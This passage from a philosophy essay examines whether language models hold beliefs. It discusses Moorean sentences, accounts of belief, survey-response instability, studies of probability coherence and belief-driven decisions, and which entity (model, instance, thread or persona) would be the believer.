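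To find out how the models reached these judgments, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations that differed in the facts, Robin's evidence, her beliefs and what she was doing. As a test of each model's idea of a speaker, they asked how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. As a test of its idea of a listener, they asked which situations she might be in, given what she had said. For the Moorean sentence M and a situation s, a listener who reasons about the speaker should follow

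P(s | M) ∝ P(s) × P(M | s)

If Robin would never say M in some situation, P(M | s) is zero, so hearing M should rule that situation out.

The models often broke this rule. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that something is so, but a feeling makes her believe that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would follow her belief and deny it, and ruled out her saying the Moorean sentence. As listeners, many of the same models still treated that situation as possible for someone who said the sentence. Without written reasoning, such errors affected 2% to 34% of the situations that a model should have excluded, depending on the model family. With written reasoning, the range rose to 27% to 58%.

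The written reasoning suggests why. When the prompt gave no context, the models rejected the Moorean sentence by citing a rule in about 70% of the traces, such as the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, but they caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

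So the models' answers show some knowledge of assertion, including that reading aloud isn't asserting, but they don't consistently predict what a speaker would say given her evidence and beliefs. Both parts of the test asked about a character, Robin, rather than having a model assert anything in its own voice, so the mismatch between the two sets of judgments doesn't show how the models themselves speak.

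Understanding an act is also different from performing it. An anthropologist can know exactly what a wedding vow requires without marrying anyone, and a six-year-old makes assertions without a theory of them. A more direct test would check whether a model that has said "The side gate is closed" on its own account then denies believing it, and what it does when a user points out the conflict. In Brandom's view, a model that withdrew one of the two claims would be doing part of what an asserter should do, though in Grice's view it would still need the right intentions.

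## Whether inconsistent answers rule out belief

Premise 3c, that words express a belief only if the belief explains them, doesn't show that a model has no beliefs. To show that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would also have to claim that a system that gives conflicting answers to a question has no belief about the answer. Whether that claim is true depends on what a belief is.

### Three accounts of belief

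On a representational account, someone believes that p if they have an internal state with the content p that combines with other beliefs in reasoning and with desires in producing action. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that such a state should meet in a language model. It should be accurate, at least on subjects the model has had a chance to learn. It should be coherent, so that if it marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it marks the denial as false. It should be uniform and work the same way for geography as for medicine. And the model must use it in producing its outputs.

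These conditions apply to the internal state and don't require identical outputs. The network computes its probabilities before an output is randomly sampled, so the same state can produce "Canberra" in nine runs and "Sydney" in the tenth. On this account, conflicting answers count against belief only if they suggest that the state is incoherent or has little effect on the output.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2002) defends a dispositional account of belief, on which a person believes something if they match the stereotype of a believer closely enough. Someone who believes that the F train stops at West 4th Street would say so if asked, would take it to get there, and would be surprised if it ran straight through. A person can also match the stereotype only in part. Someone gradually forgetting an old roommate's last name may recall it on Monday but not on Tuesday. Schwitzgebel thinks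 such a person is in between believing and not believing, and that no hidden fact settles which it is. A model that names the right target for sotorasib in only some runs could also be in between.

On the third account, interpretationism, a system has beliefs if others can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett is its best-known defender. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply it to chatbots. They think people can predict chatbots fairly well by assuming that they want to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt sets. Inconsistency matters directly on this account because it makes a model harder to predict. An observer who attributes to a model the belief that the train stops at West 4th Street will predict "yes" and be wrong whenever the model outputs "no". But a few failed predictions don't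 refute the attribution if it works well overall.

### People who change their answers

In 1948, American pollsters asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send home the news as they saw it. About 37% of people said yes when this question came first, compared with 73% when it followed a question about whether Communist countries should admit American reporters.

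The political scientists John Zaller and Stanley Feldman explained such results in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that most people don't have a ready-made opinion on every issue. People have many considerations, some on each side, and they answer based on whichever come to mind. The question about American reporters brings fairness to mind. Someone who answers the same question months later may think of different considerations and switch sides.

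In a simplified version of the theory, a person recalls three considerations at random and goes with the majority. If 60% of her considerations favour "yes", she says yes with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65, and her answers in two interviews conflict about 46% of the time. If 95% of them favour "yes", her answers conflict only about 1% of the time. The same process therefore produces unstable answers on some questions and stable answers on others, as sampling does in a language model.

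Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, repeatedly asked models to judge the probability of the same event. The models' judgments varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near the ends, as people's judgments do.

The comparison is limited because question-order effects are a kind of sensitivity to context, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside, and because nobody can return a person to exactly the same state and ask again. Zaller and Feldman also concluded that many respondents have no fixed attitude behind their answers, so a sceptic could accept the comparison and say the same of models. But that conclusion would apply only to questions that get inconsistent answers.

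### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps an observer predict what it will do. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves secretly among them, and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

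They asked each model 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the unknown fact was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for decisions. Some of these gave a probability threshold for acting, some offered a bet, and some specified how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other. A model that consistently treated the chance of kidney disease as 15% would recommend screening if the threshold was 10% but not if it was 20%. It would also accept a bet on the disease being present that paid 9 points for every point risked, but not one that paid 4.

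The models answered at temperature 1 and reasoned in writing first, so each answer came at the end of its own partly random path. Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which a single number z, between 0 and 1, stands for the degree of belief in each case. For a decision j, the probability of acting is given by

logit P(act) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z / (1 − z). The number αⱼ helps set the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to act or not, and βⱼ sets how sharply its behaviour changes around that point. Suppose the point is z = 0.2. With β = 2, the model acts about 17% of the time when z is 0.1 and 75% of the time when z is 0.3. With β = 10, it almost never acts at 0.1 and almost always does at 0.3.

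To test the fit, they took cases they had not used in fitting, inferred z from a model's answers about likelihood, and used it to predict the model's decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers. Each prediction score was the share of pairs of cases put in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' answers. Predictions for weaker models scored much lower, though these models' decisions still tended to follow z.

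For the strongest models, the predictions remained accurate on subject areas and ways of posing a decision that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in other terms, but this effect nearly disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as all the remaining answers combined.

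This is strong evidence against the idea that each run produces an unrelated answer. On an interpretationist account, it is also direct evidence of belief, at least for these kinds of decision. A representationalist will want more evidence, because a system could do extremely well on this test without having beliefs. An ordinary risk calculator could do so by computing one score per patient and basing all 16 answers on it, and few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

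### Branching the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's apparent belief depends on the reasoning it writes before answering. For 30 cases in each area, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about the unknown fact. They then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 750 answers per model in each area. If it didn't matter which passage the model had written, answers that followed the same passage would be no more alike than answers that followed different ones.

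They were considerably more alike. With B for the variance between passages and W for the variance among answers that follow the same passage, the share of the variation due to the passage is

B / (B + W)

This share was typically about one half. Different early reasoning can therefore lead a model to report a different probability for the same patient, and the difference persists when the model answers again from the same point. The forking tokens that Bigelow and colleagues looked for show the same dependence at a much smaller scale.

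However, the figure covers only variation within a case. Suppose, as an invented example, a model's probabilities for one patient typically vary by 5 percentage points between passages and by another 5 within each passage. The passage then explains 25 / (25 + 25), or half, of the variance for that patient. If the average probabilities for different patients vary by 20 points, the total variance is 400 + 25 + 25, and the passage explains less than 6% of it. A belief could therefore depend measurably on the path and still depend mostly on the patient.

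A further experiment supports this reading. Smolin and Wilder had the two models write 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each. They then used the answers after one passage to predict those after another passage about the same case. The predictions were usually better than chance, and evidence from the same passage generally improved them, sometimes by a lot. So different runs of a model tend to share a view of the case, which each run's reasoning then adjusts. Neither model was among the strongest in the study, so the balance between the shared view and each run's reasoning may differ in stronger models.

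### Probabilities that do not add up

Some philosophers think belief requires more coherence than a system that samples its outputs can have. Goldstein (2024) argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that inconsistency follows from how models turn probabilities into text. Suppose three candidates are running for mayor. A model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when a user asks whether Adams will win, 0.4 when the user asks about Brown, and 0.8 when the user asks whether one of those two will win. These probabilities are coherent, but at temperature zero the model will output "no", "no" and "yes", which cannot all be true. At temperature 1, if the user asks each question in a separate conversation, the three answers will be consistent only about 46% of the time.

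The example can also support the opposite conclusion. If coherent probabilities inside a model can produce inconsistent answers, then inconsistent answers don't show that the model lacks a coherent internal state. Goldstein replies that such a state would still not be a belief, because beliefs combine with desires to produce action, whereas a model selects its outputs by their probability. But selection is only the last step. The network must first compute the probabilities, and the sampling rule allows that computation to weigh how likely an outcome is against how good it would be. When the stakes changed, the strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study changed their decisions at close to the right point, as they would if they weighed outcomes this way.

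Goldstein also points out that the difficulty disappears within a single conversation. If the text already contains the answer that Adams has a 30% chance and Brown a 40% chance, a good enough model will give 70% for the two together, because its answers are path-dependent. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, and thinks the second is more plausibly said to have beliefs.

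Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with questions about future events. They looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them. Someone who gives one outcome a 60% chance and the only alternative a 50% chance should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the first happens, and 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the second does. Only one ticket will pay, so they lose ten cents either way. When Filbry and colleagues asked for the probabilities in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and probability rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one scenario out of 30. These rates count every violation equally, whatever its size.

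A coherent believer must also follow Bayes' rule when revising beliefs in light of new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting models to use evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better results on the task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' own probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so calculating exactly from them compounds the error. Filbry and colleagues found that models that answered immediately departed widely from Bayes' rule, while models that reasoned in writing came close to the exact result on problems with a simple solution.

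Path-dependence can be coherent or incoherent. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports experiments in which models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with each answer added to the text before the next. A perfectly coherent believer's probabilities may change as the answers accumulate, but at every step the average of the possible next values, weighted by probability, should equal the present value. This is called the martingale property. Suppose a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.88 and Sydney 0.12, and would raise Canberra to 0.95 after outputting "Canberra". To have the property, it must lower Canberra to about 0.37 after outputting "Sydney", since 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12 × 0.37 is about 0.88. The models tested lacked the property in the early rounds, where their probabilities drifted, so their path-dependence was partly incoherent.

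Models' stated probabilities can also differ from what guides their decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, and in a separate conversation asked for a diagnosis. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis helped predict whether the patient had the condition even when the stated probability was already known, so the stated probability did not contain everything the model had worked out about the patient. The improvement was small for the strongest models. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning.

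Yamin and colleagues describe such an agent as knowing more than it says. This is evidence against treating the stated probability as the model's exact belief, but little evidence against the model having a belief. Random sampling alone could produce part of the gap between what the model knows and what it says. If a model's underlying estimate is 30% and sampling makes it report 25% in one conversation, a diagnosis made in another conversation gives a second, independent indication of the 30% estimate.

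Whether incoherent answers rule out belief depends partly on how incoherent they are. Goldstein suggests that, on a dispositional account, it might be enough for models to be coherent as often as people are. People's probability judgments also break the rules of probability, and Zhu and Griffiths found that models' errors resemble people's.

### Whose belief it would be

If a model gives a 20% chance of kidney disease in one conversation and 30% in another, it matters whether one believer gave both answers. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to something with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether these are real beliefs. He attributes them to a thread, a sequence of processing linked by the record of one conversation, even if the company switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*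 that he rejects the model itself as the believer partly because it behaves so differently across conversations.

Beckmann and Butlin give more weight to the instance. At each token, the network stores vectors that it uses to compute later tokens, and they argue that these vectors carry forward states resembling beliefs and intentions. A different model can't use these vectors, so if one took over the carrot poem after "His hunger", it would have to process the text afresh and might plan an ending other than "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin think the conversation would then have had two minds in succession.

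Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the possibility that the believer is a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, such as the helpful assistant. In a small experiment, they used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but moved the vectors the network had stored for its own earlier words towards the assistant character. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original vectors and a "language model" every time with the altered ones. They also cite Lampinen and colleagues, who found that even an internal direction that separates true claims from false ones can depend on the persona.

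They describe two versions of this view. In the first, the believer is the part of a single conversation in which one persona is active. In the second, the believer is whatever in the model produces that persona across all conversations. If the same persona appears in two conversations, there are two believers on the first version and one on the second.

| Candidate believer | Same model and persona in two conversations | Change of model within a conversation | Change of persona within a conversation |
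|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One believer | Two | One |
| Instance | Two | Two | One |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Persona within an instance | Two | Two | Two |
| Persona across a model | One | Two | Two |

Conflicting answers from separate conversations therefore count against a settled belief only if the believer is the model or a persona shared across its conversations. For the other candidates, such as an instance, the conflicting answers are a disagreement between two believers. Even a single instance isn't guaranteed to be consistent, however. In the branching test, about half of the variation in answers remained even when they followed the same passage, so an instance that had finished its reasoning could still give somewhat different answers.

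The branching results also suggest that the level of description can vary with the purpose. A reader can use what a model tends to output across runs to predict what it will output about a new patient, but should look at the particular passage of reasoning to predict what the model will recommend after it. Smolin and Wilder expect the useful description to lie between the model and the instance, since training gives all instances much of the same knowledge.

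### Beliefs that could have gone otherwise

People reach many of their beliefs by paths that could easily have been different. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford over Harvard. At Oxford he came to accept a distinction between truths that hold by virtue of meaning and truths that depend on facts. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, and he thought he would probably have done the same there. This made him worry about whether he was entitled to his belief, though it gave him no reason to doubt that he held it.

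Likewise, if a different random draw would have led an instance to the opposite conclusion, that may be a good reason not to trust the conclusion. Whether the instance believes it depends on how the conclusion affects what the instance does next. A person who guesses a quiz answer doesn't believe it just because they guessed it, and wouldn't bet much on it or plan around it. In Smolin and Wilder's test, answers that followed a passage of reasoning usually predicted the other answers after that passage better than answers from another branch did. The path had affected a range of probabilities and decisions, as forming a belief would.

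The later answers may well merely follow the passage, but that doesn't clearly exclude belief. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes a museum's address in a notebook and consults it whenever he wants to go there. They argued that the notebook serves as his memory, and that he believes what is written in it even before he looks it up. Many philosophers disagree, but their objection would apply equally if chance had played no part in what the notebook contained.

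Path-dependence creates a more specific problem for premise 3c when the word comes before the belief. Suppose a model has no preference between Canberra and Sydney, outputs "Sydney" by chance, then describes Sydney as the seat of government and recommends it to someone wanting to visit parliament. By then the instance may believe that Sydney is the capital. If so, its later sentences express that belief, but its first word doesn't, because the belief didn't exist yet and so can't explain it. If the model had instead reasoned in writing before answering "Sydney", the belief could explain the answer, even if an early random draw had decided which way the reasoning went.
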